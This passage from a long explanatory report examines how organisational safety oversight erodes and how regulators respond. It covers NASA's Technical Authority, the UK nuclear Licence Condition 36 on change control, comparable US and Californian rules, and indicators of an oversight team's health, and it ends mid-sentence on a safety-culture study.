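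Recruitment has weaknesses as an indicator too. Applications also fall when private companies pay more, and a team that rarely hires has too few cases to show a trend. The modellers assumed that the Authority's prestige affects its ability to attract good people. That is plausible, but the simulation cannot confirm it because the link was built in.

### The tipping point in contracting out

In an earlier version of the model, which lacked the detailed sub-model of the Authority, risk barely changed as NASA contracted out more of its work, until NASA could no longer integrate the contractors' work and oversee its safety. Beyond that threshold, risk rose steeply. An agency that contracted out a little more each year would therefore have years of evidence that outsourcing was safe, but could not tell from it how close it was to the threshold.

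NASA's oversight of Boeing's Starliner capsule failed in a similar way. In 2024 the capsule lost five thrusters as it approached the International Space Station on its first crewed flight, and NASA brought the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), investigators listed NASA's "hands-off contract approach" among the root causes because it limited what NASA knew about the capsule's development. They also blamed Boeing's weak systems engineering and a NASA culture that put its suppliers' success ahead of technical rigour. The case supports the idea that contracting out can lead an agency to lose oversight, but a single programme cannot show whether risk rises gradually or at a threshold.

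### How far to trust the simulation

The group built the model from Leveson's long experience with NASA, interviews with current and former employees, accident reports, books and journalism. Some of its results follow closely from these inputs and the modellers' assumptions. To test a more independent safety function, for example, the modellers gave it better reporting, better reviews and more power, and risk fell. Their checks showed that each sub-model behaved sensibly, such as by keeping safety resources constant when there was no pressure to change them. They did not compare the indicators with a real record of NASA becoming more dangerous, and Dulac and colleagues said that the indicators still needed evaluating on the real system. The Authority's own programme partly funded the research, but the group still warned that the trusted agents lacked the warrant holders' protection from project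 budgets and schedules, which made the Authority less independent than it looked.

The simulation is therefore more useful for choosing what to monitor than for setting thresholds. A regulator could reasonably conclude from it that backlogs and recruitment deserve attention before waivers do, but not how large a backlog is dangerous. NASA was also reorganising so quickly that, by 2007, Dulac, Owens and colleagues said their model of the Authority needed updating.

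### What happened to the real Authority

The real Authority took time to set up. In May 2004, nine months after the Columbia board reported, NASA's heads of engineering and safety were still working out its details, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). By 2005 the Authority was operating under the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, SpaceNews reported. That August, seven of the 26 members of an independent panel on the shuttle's return to flight blamed NASA's leadership for persistent cultural problems and declining engineering rigour, according to Harwood's *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (2005).

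The arrangement outlasted the shuttle and is now called Technical Authority. It lets NASA employees at any level take a safety concern to leaders outside their own chain of command. In July 2025 NASA staff published a letter of protest after the agency's leaders said they might change the system. The letter, quoted in WTTW News' *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025), argued that any changes should serve safety rather than anticipate budget cuts. One employee at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center defended the system but asked not to be named, for fear of retribution. If that fear was widespread, the system was already less useful than its formal rules would suggest.

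NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1968 after the Apollo 1 fire, addressed the subject in its 2025 annual report. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources, and sustained commitment from leaders. The panel was concerned that leadership changes, staff departures and uncertain budgets could weaken NASA's oversight of its commercial partners. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports the panel's warning that budget cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, replied that the agency was rebuilding its skills, partly by converting contractor jobs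 to civil service posts.

In May 2026 NASA gave the post of chief engineer to its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, who also manages the directors of its field centres. NASA presented the move as protecting continuity and autonomy in engineering decisions. It may, because a chief engineer of that rank is hard to ignore, and the directorates that run the missions now report to the administrator rather than to Kshatriya. But the centres supply people and facilities to those missions, so the chief engineer now shares responsibility for delivering the missions. His holding both roles deserves scrutiny under the Columbia board's reasoning about dual roles.

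In October NASA named Christina Koch acting deputy chief engineer. Koch, an engineer and astronaut, had flown around the Moon on Artemis II that April. A respected appointee is an encouraging sign by the simulation's recruitment test, but one temporary appointment is very little evidence.

These changes do not establish that the Technical Authority has eroded. A shrinking workforce suggests a loss of resources, but the effect on the Authority depends on its workload and its share of the losses, which could be large or small. Successful flights do not settle the question either. Artemis II, a single mission, would probably have succeeded even if its risk had been twice what NASA believed.

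At its public meeting on 22 October 2026, the panel praised Isaacman for many positive changes at NASA but was concerned about the plans for Artemis IV, the first crewed Moon landing since 1972. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's observation that NASA requires only one uncrewed test landing, followed by an engine restart, and no demonstration that the lander can return to lunar orbit. Isaacman wants astronauts on the Moon before January 2029. The panel said it would formally recommend that NASA re-examine the mission's objectives and possibly its design.

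## Controlling organisational change before it happens

Regulators cannot infer from a clean safety record that oversight is intact, but organisational change control is meant to let them examine a reorganisation before it happens, while the old structure still exists for comparison. Britain's nuclear industry has one of the strictest versions. Licence Condition 36 requires companies at every licensed nuclear site to assess the safety of their reorganisations in advance, and allows ONR to halt them.

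### Origins in the staff cuts of the 1990s

In June 1998 British regulators audited Dounreay, a site in the north of Scotland where the UK Atomic Energy Authority was supposed to be dismantling old nuclear plants. They found that four years of organisational changes had "so weakened the management and technical base at Dounreay" that the site was poorly placed to do the work, according to The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay*. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the site had more contract staff, fewer experienced workers and blurred responsibilities for safety. The regulators made 143 recommendations, the magazine reported, although the chief inspector, Laurence Williams, considered Dounreay safe at the time.

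British Energy, which the government had privatised in 1996, ran eight nuclear power stations through two subsidiaries, and both were cutting staff. In 1998 it proposed to merge their management and technical teams on 1 January 1999. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor, agreed to the merger of the boards and some functions unrelated to safety, but withheld agreement to the rest until it had audited the staff cuts. The stations were still running acceptably, but NII explained in a statement printed by Nuclear Engineering International that it could not "afford to wait until it is too late".

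Inspectors interviewed more than 250 people in the spring of 1999. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an anti-nuclear campaign group, filed their report with the American regulator in February 2000 in a dispute about a reactor that British Energy's joint venture wanted to take over. The inspectors found that the two subsidiaries had cut staff because they expected less work. At the English subsidiary the work had not fallen, and contractors filled the gap, including some people the company had just released. Staff at both subsidiaries were working long hours and recording only some of them. Neither subsidiary had clearly defined the skills it had to keep, and in several specialisms only one expert remained.

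Both subsidiaries already had a procedure for controlling such changes, which NII had inspected in 1997 and 1998 and found generally acceptable. The problem was largely how managers used it. A requirement to train a replacement before someone left became an open-ended commitment to "provide training", and managers signed some of the justifications after the person had gone. NII required both subsidiaries to stop cutting staff until they could forecast their workload reliably and show that their change procedures would protect safety. It published the audit, with 103 recommendations, in January 2000, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*.

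NII added Condition 36 to every site licence in August 1999, months after it had held up part of British Energy's reorganisation without a licence condition written for that purpose. The Dounreay and British Energy audits probably influenced the new condition, but Williams gave a parliamentary committee a more general reason. Nuclear Engineering International reported that he described outsourcing and staff cuts across the industry and said the condition would help NII to control these changes.

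### The six paragraphs

ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors that ONR updated in April 2026, gives the current wording. In plain terms, the company that holds the licence must do the following:

1. Provide and maintain enough money and people to operate the site safely.
2. Make and follow adequate arrangements for controlling any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety.
3. Submit to ONR, for approval, whichever parts of those arrangements ONR specifies.
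4. Leave the approved arrangements unaltered unless ONR approves the alteration.
5. Classify changes by their importance to safety, document why each proposed change is safe, and send the documents to ONR where appropriate.
6. Halt a change if ONR directs it to, and not restart without ONR's consent.

Paragraph 1 sets a standard that the company must meet at all times, so it also covers a safety function that has always been weak. Paragraphs 2 to 5 address erosion by making the company compare what it has now with what it proposes. Paragraph 4 also prevents managers from loosening the procedure shortly before they need to use it.

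The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004), a consensus statement by specialists from the agency's member countries, says regulators should mainly oversee a company's procedure for organisational change and leave most individual changes alone. It accepts that a company is entitled to manage its own affairs and control its costs. This division of responsibility is a response to the objection, which paragraph 6 may raise, that a regulator with the power to halt a reorganisation will end up running the company.

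ONR takes a similar approach. In its more detailed guide, *Organisational change* (2024), ONR says it expects to use its power to halt a change rarely, and to follow any halt with discussions about an amended version. The condition lets ONR stop a reorganisation but not design another. The objection still has some force, because once ONR has agreed to a team of eight, it will find it harder to argue later that eight is too few.

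ONR relies on "derived powers" for everyday control. Companies write these powers into their own arrangements with ONR's agreement, for example as a rule that the largest changes need ONR's agreement before they start. The powers have no formal legal basis of their own, but a company that ignored one would breach the licence condition, because paragraph 2 requires it to follow its own arrangements. Breaching a licence condition is a criminal offence.

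### Writing the baseline

The procedure starts from a baseline, a written statement of the structure, posts and skills that the company needs to stay safe. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) recommends that the baseline describe a fully capable organisation rather than the minimum for safe operation. It should also identify weak points, such as a subject that only one employee understands.

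ONR asks inspectors to check that the organisation has justified its size and structure in the baseline and has not simply assumed that the present ones are adequate. A company that copied its baseline from the current staff list would accept any past erosion as the new standard. British Energy's problem was more basic, since it was cutting staff without knowing the minimum it had to keep.

The company must presume that every post and every change may affect safety until the manager who wants to exempt it shows otherwise. The presumption extends to human resources, finance and procurement, because a recruitment freeze can shrink an oversight team without any decision by its own managers. BP's Texas City refinery made no such presumption in practice and rarely reviewed its budget cuts for safety.

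Replacing one person with an equally qualified successor does not normally trigger the procedure, but it applies when several people in the same area change at once or when their duties shift. ONR also suggests using it for long-standing vacancies, so managers should assess the effect of leaving a post empty even if the post still formally exists.

### Classifying a change by the harm it could do

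The company next assesses how much harm a proposal could do if managers planned or implemented it badly. At this stage it has to ignore any precautions they plan to take. Otherwise a manager could propose to halve a team, promise to hire contractors instead, and use that promise to classify the change as minor, so that the promise itself would escape the scrutiny it most needed.

ONR illustrates the system with four categories, which companies may adapt:

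| Category | Possible harm | Example | ONR's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major | Large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a function important to nuclear safety | The change cannot start without ONR's agreement |
| 2 | Significant | A significant cut to a team with a safety role | The company gives at least 20 working days' written notice, and ONR may decide that its agreement is needed |
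| 3 | Minor | A small cut to a team | The company enters the change in a register, which ONR may sample |
| 4 | Negligible | A cut to a team with little or no safety role | As for Category 3 |

A competent person should independently check the category, and a change on the border between two categories belongs in the higher one. ONR can also call in a Category 3 or 4 change for review, and the company must then wait.

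Without categories, every change would face the same delay, which could do more harm than good. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warned that a regulator who examined every change would waste a lot of effort and delay some changes that improve safety. Under ONR's system, only Category 1 changes always wait for ONR's agreement, and ONR expects few of them. The notice period for Category 2 changes is about four weeks, and ONR can end it early.

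Large redundancy programmes take longer, because ONR expects to hear about them before the company begins its statutory consultation with staff. That delay is easier to defend, since a company cannot readily rehire a specialist who has taken another job. Resignations, however, do not need approval, and the Safety Directors Forum accepts that a company may be unable to complete its assessment in time if the person leaving has a short notice period.

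### Justification, review and monitoring

For any change above Category 4, the manager proposing it writes down the reasons for it, assesses the risks and prepares a plan. The risk assessment covers both the new structure and the transition to it, when people may be doing their old jobs while training for new ones. ONR considers that in many cases the assessment is unlikely to be adequate without consultation with the affected staff, who know details of their work that nobody else does. The plan lists "enablers", which are conditions to meet before the change takes effect, such as having a trained replacement in post.

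Senior managers approve Category 1 and 2 changes, often with advice from the company's nuclear safety committee. The proposing manager may approve a Category 3 or 4 change if someone independent has reviewed its category. The company records every proposal in its register.

Independent review is difficult when the change concerns the independent safety team itself. The team would normally challenge the proposal, but it has an interest in its own size, as do the managers who want to shrink it. The Safety Directors Forum recommends peer review by people from other nuclear companies, which can solve this problem if the reviewers get enough information to judge the team's workload.

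While the change is under way, managers monitor leading indicators chosen for its risks, such as overtime, incomplete training or maintenance backlogs. If failure would have serious consequences, ONR suggests that the company keep, for a time, the ability to reverse the change. Afterwards the company reviews whether the change achieved its aims and updates the baseline. It should also periodically review the combined effect of all its recent changes.

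A company can complete all these steps on paper and learn nothing from them. British Energy's subsidiaries came close to this when they signed justifications for people who had already left. A quarter of a century after the condition took effect, the Safety Directors Forum reports that "many retrospective" assessments still take place because senior managers do not understand the importance of the process. This is strong evidence because the Forum is criticising its own industry. A retrospective assessment comes too late to prevent an unsafe change, and its author has a strong incentive to conclude that the change was safe.

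The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) makes a related criticism, that nuclear regulation in general puts process before outcome, so people can excuse poor results by pointing to "excellent" adherence to procedure. Condition 36 is exposed to that risk because so much of it concerns procedure. The best protection is for inspectors to look beyond the documents. ONR asks them to check that the enablers really were in place and to interview people from the boardroom to the shop floor. Interviews helped NII discover that British Energy's staff were working unrecorded hours.

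### An oversight team cut from 12 posts to 8

Suppose a nuclear company has an internal oversight team of 12. Each member has 180 days a year for inspections and reviews, so the team has 2,160 days in total, and its programme needs 1,800. Managers want to reduce the team to eight, which would leave 1,440 days, 360 too few.

If the managers propose cutting a third of the posts as a single change, the procedure should catch it. The cut is very likely a "significant reduction in the size of a team" with a safety role, which is one of ONR's examples of a Category 2 change. It could be Category 1 if the company regards it as large-scale downsizing. The managers would have to explain who will do the missing 360 days of work, notify ONR at least 20 working days ahead, and accept oversight from the board.

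The proposal could still get through. Managers might forecast that the programme will shrink to 1,440 days, which eight people could exactly cover. British Energy's subsidiaries relied on such forecasts. Managers could also make the forecast come true by cancelling inspections, so that the team matched its workload but oversaw less of the site. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the hazards, as well as the programme, have declined. ONR might also let the notice period pass without examining the forecast.

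Now suppose that the managers make four proposals, each removing one post:

| Proposal | Posts | Cut to the current team | Days available | Compared with the 1,800 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 to 11 | 8.3% | 1,980 | 180 to spare |
| Second | 11 to 10 | 9.1% | 1,800 | Exactly enough |
| Third | 10 to 9 | 10.0% | 1,620 | 180 short |
| Fourth | 9 to 8 | 11.1% | 1,440 | 360 short |

Each proposal looks like a "small reduction in the size of a team", which ONR gives as an example of a Category 3 change, so the company need not notify ONR and the proposing manager can approve all four. The first two would pass an honest workload check. ONR calls such a series of small changes "salami slicing", and expects a company to classify related changes by their combined effect. If the person checking the first proposal knows about the other three, all four should go into Category 2.

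The checker may not know that a proposal is part of a larger cut. One post might go when somebody retires, another through a transfer, a third through a recruitment freeze and a fourth when an office moves, all over two years and under different managers. The team could lose a third of its posts this way without anybody having planned it. Keeping the baseline up to date, as ONR wants, can also hide the total, because the fourth proposal will be compared with a team of nine rather than the original twelve. To see the full loss, a reviewer needs the baseline from two years earlier.

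The register should preserve the history, but an inspector who only samples it could miss the connection between the cuts. If the inspector picks ten of 200 entries at random, the chance of picking at least one of the four cuts is about 19%, and the chance of picking two or more is only about 1%. An inspector who sorted the register by team would see all four together. ONR asks inspectors to look through the register for linked changes as well as sampling it. Even a careful reader would miss the recruitment freeze if nobody had entered the empty post as a change.

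Splitting a large change into stages can be sensible because managers can stop if the first stage goes badly. In such cases, ONR asks for an overarching proposal that describes the whole reorganisation and assesses its combined risk but does not authorise any part of it. Each stage then needs its own proposal, and the company has to justify putting a stage in a lower category than the overall plan. In the example, the overarching proposal would give the final team size of eight before the first person left.

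### Boards and parent companies

A company's directors are responsible for the change procedure, but they also make some of the changes that most need it. ONR therefore applies Condition 36 to changes at every level up to and including the board. One of its examples is a reorganisation that downgrades the head of safety, who then no longer sits on the board or the executive team. A procedure that only counted staff would miss this change because no post is lost, even though the safety function loses its access to the company's most senior decision-makers.

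Changes in board membership can also matter, for instance if a merger replaces directors who understand nuclear risks with directors who do not. ONR acknowledges that this may not strictly be an organisational change, but considers it good practice to assess the risk in the same way.

Parent companies are harder to control, because the condition binds only the company that holds the licence. A parent could set a cost target like the 25% that BP gave its business units, and leave the subsidiary to find the savings. ONR expects the subsidiary to show that it can influence such decisions or limit their effect on safety, and may ask to see the agreements that determine the subsidiary's budget. The subsidiary remains responsible for nuclear safety whatever its owner decides, which gives its directors a strong argument for refusing unsafe cuts. However, this responsibility does not give ONR authority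 over the parent's budget, and directors may be reluctant to use the argument if the parent can dismiss them.

### Three other designs

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most other workplaces, has relied more on guidance. Its 2003 information sheet *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (CHIS7) is for companies whose sites could cause major accidents, such as chemical plants and oil platforms. It opens with a 1992 fire at the chemical company Hickson & Welch that killed five employees. After a reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked manager had arranged the cleaning of a vessel containing unstable sludge.

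HSE recommends that companies first get organised, then assess the risks, and finally carry out and monitor the change. Its main practical method is "mapping", in which the company lists everyone affected, all their tasks, and the skills and time each task requires, then checks who will do each task afterwards. Mapping includes occasional duties, such as emergency response, that are often not apparent from job titles. HSE also suggests testing the new structure against realistic emergencies. Mapping the oversight team's tasks would show which inspections had nobody to do them.

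CHIS7 is not compulsory, and it gives HSE no general right to advance notice of organisational changes. When HSE published it, the law required the most hazardous chemical sites to review their safety reports if they made changes that could significantly affect major accident risks, and regulators could prohibit operations if they found serious deficiencies. But a chemical company could normally reorganise first and discuss it with an inspector later.

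Under US federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(a), a nuclear plant may change its quality assurance programme without asking the NRC first if the change does not reduce the commitments the NRC has accepted. If the change does reduce them, the plant must get the NRC's approval in advance and explain why the revised programme still satisfies Appendix B. The change counts as accepted if the NRC has not replied within 60 days. Reorganisations do not count as reductions if quality staff keep the authority and freedom that Appendix B requires.

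An inspector can apply this test by comparing two documents, which makes it more predictable than a judgement about possible harm. However, it protects only what the plant has promised. If the programme describes an oversight team but does not commit to 12 posts, the plant can cut the team to eight without approval. The plant is also the first to judge whether its quality staff will remain independent enough.

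In 2017, after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted a rule that required oil refineries to assess certain organisational changes in writing before making them. These were staffing cuts, reductions in employees' classification levels, changes in shift length, and increases of 15% or more in employees' responsibilities. The rule covered changes that lasted more than 90 days and affected operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. Refineries had to let employees take part in the assessment, and the refinery manager or a deputy had to certify that it was accurate. The refinery did not need a regulator's approval.

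A staffing cut of any size triggers the Californian assessment, so cutting one post at a time does not avoid it. The 15% threshold is easier to get around. If a team shares its work equally, each of the four cuts in the example raises the workload of those who remain by 9% to 12.5%, which is below the threshold, although the total increase is 50%. A refinery that kept its staff but added duties in similar steps might never have to assess the added duties.

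| Design | Role of the regulator beforehand | Team cut from 12 to 8 at once | Four cuts of one post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 36 | Agreement or notice for larger changes | ONR receives notice | May pass as minor unless someone links them |
| CHIS7 | Usually none | The company should assess it | The company should assess each one |
| 10 CFR 50.54(a) | Approval of reduced commitments | Needs approval only if it reduces a commitment | Same test for each one |
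| California's 2017 rule | None | The refinery must assess it | The refinery must assess each one |

Of the four, only Condition 36 would normally give a regulator advance notice of the single large cut. California's trigger suits small cuts better, because nobody has to judge whether one post is significant. A regulator could combine the two by requiring notice whenever a safety team lost more than a fixed share of its posts over, say, three years.

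### Whether the condition has stopped or altered a change

Clear examples of Condition 36 stopping a reorganisation are hard to find. The British Energy case is the best evidence that a regulator can delay one, but NII withheld its agreement there before the condition existed.

More recent inspections at Dounreay show Condition 36 in routine use. In August 2023 ONR inspected how the site was managing change after joining Magnox, a company that decommissions old nuclear stations, and rated its compliance with Condition 36 Green, the best rating available (ONR, *Dounreay*, 2023). The site then began a reorganisation called "Fit For the Future". ONR inspected whether this was affecting safety but gave no rating on Condition 36 (ONR, *Dounreay*, 2024). An inspection in June 2026 again produced a Green rating (ONR, *Dounreay*, 2026).

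These inspections show that ONR keeps returning to a site where reorganisation once did serious damage. A Green rating means ONR was satisfied with the company's compliance, but it does not show whether the condition improved the company's plans or they were already sound.

The condition may have most of its effect before anyone writes a formal proposal. A manager who expects questions from ONR might drop a plan to cut the oversight team, or propose losing two posts instead of four, and neither decision would appear in enforcement records. But those records would look the same if ONR were letting poor proposals through. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the first drafts of proposals with what companies eventually did, and counting how often the category rose, the cuts shrank or the company withdrew the plan.

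## Indicators of a safety function's health

Organisational change control can catch only the changes that a company submits to it. An oversight team may also weaken because a vacancy stays open or managers stop answering its letters, and nobody proposes these as changes. Inspectors look for such losses with indicators, which are signs they can check repeatedly during normal operations.

A good indicator changes when independent oversight erodes, does so early enough for somebody to act, is hard to manipulate and is available to outsiders. Few measures meet all four tests. An outsider can easily obtain a count of oversight staff, but that count does not change when the team starts reporting to a manager whose work it reviews. The team's view of its influence would probably change within weeks, but an outsider can learn it only by asking, and the staff may be afraid to answer frankly.

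ONR's guides list dozens of features for inspectors to look for, and the Safety Directors Forum suggests 16 measures a nuclear company can apply to its own oversight team. Many of these relate to the four things a safety function can lose: authority, resources, information and access to the organisation's leaders.

### Authority

ONR suggests that companies let their oversight teams issue formal letters of safety concern, which managers must answer. Managers who decide not to act should record their reasons. The letters and replies leave a dated record, so an inspector can count them, see how long each reply took and read the reasons. If replies that used to take two weeks now take three months, or the reasons are now only a sentence long, the team has probably lost authority, even though managers still answer every letter.

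ONR also expects the board to see the actions that arise from independent challenge and to track them to completion. A growing list of overdue actions is therefore another sign of erosion, and it should appear in the board's papers.

The power to delay a restart is harder to assess because a team may rarely use it. The Safety Directors Forum describes a common arrangement called concurrence, in which the oversight team says whether it supports a decision but the manager remains responsible for it. An inspector could compare how often the team withheld its support with how often managers went ahead anyway. If the team has supported every restart for five years, the plant may have been well run, or the team may have stopped objecting. The inspector would have to read some of the team's assessments to find out which.

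A manager overruling a safety adviser is weaker evidence of erosion. Advisers have no power to insist, and a manager may have good reasons for choosing another option. ONR asks inspectors to look for evidence that managers considered the advice, which is a fairer test than whether they followed it.

### Resources

ONR's inspectors do not normally examine a company's finances on routine visits. ONR tells them to watch instead for indirect signs that the company has become less able or less willing to pay for safety:

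- safety improvements that have no funding
- persistent staff shortages
- posts held for long periods by people who lack the required qualifications and experience
- headcount cuts that do not match the workload
- delays to maintenance and other safety work

These signs apply to the whole company, but an inspector can look for most of them in the oversight team alone. Each can have an innocent cause. A post may stay empty because few people in the country have the right skills, and an improvement may be late because it is technically difficult. ONR asks inspectors to check for such explanations before escalating. If the company cannot justify a finding, inspectors should pursue it even when a parent company or government body controls the budget.

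The Safety Directors Forum suggests tracking the percentage of the oversight team's baseline posts that are filled and the percentage of its planned assessments that it completes over a year. Both percentages depend on the baseline and programme the company uses. For example, the team that managers cut from 12 posts to eight had 1,440 days for a programme that needed 1,800. If the company also reduced the baseline to eight posts and the programme to 1,440 days, both measures could be 100%. Against the original baseline and programme, they would be 67% and 80%.

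ONR warns that "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient" and asks inspectors to confirm that the people in them can realistically do the job. For example, a specialist who spends three days a week on another project may be listed as filling a full post but has less than half the week left for it.

### Access and information

ONR wants the challenge team to have a direct route to the board. It also wants nuclear safety to be independently represented on the board, ideally by a dedicated safety director, and non-executive directors to be able to commission independent advice.

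An organisation chart can confirm that these routes exist, but board minutes are better evidence that people use them. An inspector could check the minutes for how often the head of oversight attended in the past three years, how long the board spent on the team's report, and whether the report reached the board in the team's own words. Under the Safety Directors Forum's guidance, a team uses the emergency route, going straight to the chief executive or a board member, only in the "highly unusual event" that it cannot resolve a serious concern in the normal way. A year without such an appeal is therefore normal, and it is more useful to ask team members whether they know how to make one than to count appeals.

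Formal restrictions on an oversight team's access are the clearest sign that it has lost information. The team's mandate should list any areas closed to it, so that an inspector can compare the list from year to year. Informal restrictions are more common, if only because they need no approval, and are harder to see. An inspector can check for them by tracing the sources of the figures in the team's latest report. If the managers under review supplied all of them, the team has little basis for disagreeing, as NASA's safety staff found before the Columbia accident.

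ONR's guide also suggests asking the board, managers and workforce whether there are signs that nuclear safety is getting worse. Inspectors can then compare the answers. If the workforce can name several signs and the directors can name none, information is not reaching the board.

The Safety Directors Forum asks companies to record "missed opportunity events", which are problems revealed by an incident or a regulator's visit that the oversight team should have found first. Suppose a regulator finds 20 significant problems at a site in one year, and the team had already reported 15 of them. If the team had reported only eight of the next 20, it is probably missing more than it used to. Managers would find this measure hard to manipulate because half the data comes from the regulator. But it gives a late warning, since the problems already exist by the time anyone counts them.

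### The indicators compared

In the table, "leading" and "lagging" refer to the risk of an accident rather than to erosion.

| Indicator | Loss it detects | Leading or lagging | Source of data | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of concern answered late or without reasons | Authority | Leading | Letters and replies | Engineers need time to investigate |
| Managers proceed without the team's support | Authority | Often lagging, because the risky decision has been made | Concurrence records | The manager had better information |
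| Overdue actions from independent challenge | Authority | Leading | Board papers | A supplier is late |
| Long-standing vacancies | Resources | Leading | Baseline and staff records | Specialists are scarce everywhere |
| Posts held for long periods by unqualified people | Resources | Leading | Training records | Training for the post takes years |
| Headcount falls faster than workload | Resources | Leading | Old and new baselines, work programmes | The site has removed a major hazard |
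| Safety improvements without funding | Resources | Often lagging, because a known weakness remains | Improvement plans and budgets | The design is not ready |
| Planned assessments not completed | Resources | Leading | Oversight programme | An urgent investigation took priority |
| Head of safety leaves the board or reports lower down | Access | Leading | Organisation charts, board minutes | A new route works equally well |
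| More areas closed to the team | Information | Leading | The team's mandate | Security rules changed |
| Outsiders find problems first | Information or resources | Lagging | Regulator's and team's findings | The regulator looked harder than usual |

The company holds most of the data. A nuclear inspector has the legal power to ask for them, but a journalist, investor or member of the public could usually see only changes to the board and whatever the regulator publishes.

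### When a measure becomes a target

The Safety Directors Forum says that four of its 16 measures should be close to zero: draft reports that need rework, findings that managers reject, findings that the team has to escalate, and missed opportunities. It reasons that competent assessors produce sound findings and a healthy organisation accepts them. This reasoning is correct but incomplete, because a team that never says anything unwelcome would also score close to zero on rejections and escalations.

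Suppose an oversight team makes 80 findings in a year and managers reject eight. If the head of the team gets a bonus for keeping rejections low, the easiest way to earn it is to leave out findings that managers might dispute. The next year the team makes 60 findings, all minor, and managers reject none. The rejection rate has improved because the team's authority has declined. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, meaning that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it.

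Managers can distort other indicators in similar ways, by filling vacancies with unqualified people, answering letters of concern promptly with a standard paragraph, or shrinking a programme so that 100% of it is completed. Most of these tricks worsen a second measure, so it helps to read measures in pairs. An inspector could compare rejected findings with the number and seriousness of all findings, and filled posts with training records. ONR similarly asks whether companies combine their performance indicators with audits, reviews and other qualitative evidence. A company can also remove much of the reason to distort the measures by not tying pay to them.

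### Airlines under financial pressure

American aviation regulators have tried to anticipate erosion by monitoring the pressures that cause it. A US airline needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation, which checks its finances and management, and safety authority from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In its guidance, the FAA tells inspectors to look for signs that an airline's resources no longer match its operations. Groff's *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (2008), a research report for the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the system worked at the time.

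The FAA's guidance separates "stressors", such as new competition on important routes, from indicators that an airline is struggling to cope. These include leading indicators, such as staff turnover and management restructuring, and lagging ones, such as unpaid bills and bankruptcy. "Leading" and "lagging" here are relative to financial trouble rather than accidents, and the FAA does not regard any of the signs as proof that an airline is unsafe.

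The indicators could achieve little without a rule for acting on them, as an accident in 2005 showed. On 19 December, the right wing of a seaplane operated by Chalk's Ocean Airways broke off shortly after take-off from Miami, killing all 20 people aboard. The airline had failed to find and properly repair fatigue cracks in the wing. Before the accident, a financial analyst at the Department of Transportation had learned that Chalk's was cancelling flights for maintenance, and had asked the FAA's inspector about the airline's safety record. The inspector's answer helped persuade the analyst to defer a decision on the airline's fitness. According to Groff, the FAA's guidance suggested that the agency should change its surveillance of the airline because of the airline's finances and staff turnover, but the FAA did not do so.

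The department's inspector general had criticised the guidance six months earlier because it did not specify when or how to adjust surveillance. Few inspectors asked for financial data, and those who did usually waited until the airline had started making changes in response to its losses. One airline's bankruptcy took six months to appear in the FAA's database.

In March 2006 the FAA gave inspectors a scoring system. On financial stability, for example, an inspector considered whether the airline was postponing discretionary spending such as training, selling assets such as spare parts, or losing valuable suppliers:

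- all three problems scored 1–2
- two scored 3–5
- one scored 6–7
- none scored 8–9
- a financially stable airline scored 10

The inspector added this to scores for other areas, and a low total required a formal review of the airline's risks. This addressed the lack of a threshold, although Groff still considered identifying safety problems caused by financial stress "largely subjective".

The FAA once tried to keep a list of financially distressed airlines but abandoned it because the agency could not defend the ratings. Airlines respond differently to the same losses, so a label based on finances alone would be unfair to those that protect their safety spending. A score used only to decide where inspectors look next is easier to defend.

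Even with such tools, the FAA acts in response to safety events. Skift (2024) reported that in March 2024 the agency increased its oversight of United Airlines after a series of incidents and warned that it might delay the airline's future projects.

Financial distress gives a company a motive to cut its oversight team, so a regulator can use it to decide which companies to examine. It is not evidence of erosion, and the regulator still needs the indicators in the table to find out whether a company has made cuts.

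### Plant barriers

Chemical and oil companies often use process-safety indicators, which measure the condition of the barriers that keep hazardous substances contained. HSE published a guide to developing them, HSG254, in 2006, and the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard, RP 754, in 2010. Typical indicators are leaks, equipment failures and backlogs of maintenance and inspection.

Measures such as the percentage of valve tests completed on time may not change when independent oversight erodes, although their link to physical accidents is more direct and easier to explain than that of a vacancy in the oversight team. For example, a company could stop its independent checks on pressure-relief valves while the valves still work and managers still report that 98% of tests took place on time. That figure will not fall until the testing itself slips, and by then nobody independent is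 checking whether it is accurate.

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, criticises most of the industry's standards for treating an accident as a chain of events, usually beginning with the failure of a component. Such standards tend to overlook indirect causes, such as a change in management that weakens several barriers at once.

### Whether the measures predict anything

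A plausible indicator may still fail to predict safety. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested a general survey of safety culture at 63 nuclear power sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. In the summer of 2010 they invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to take part, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The final analysis used 60 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", which workers rated from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

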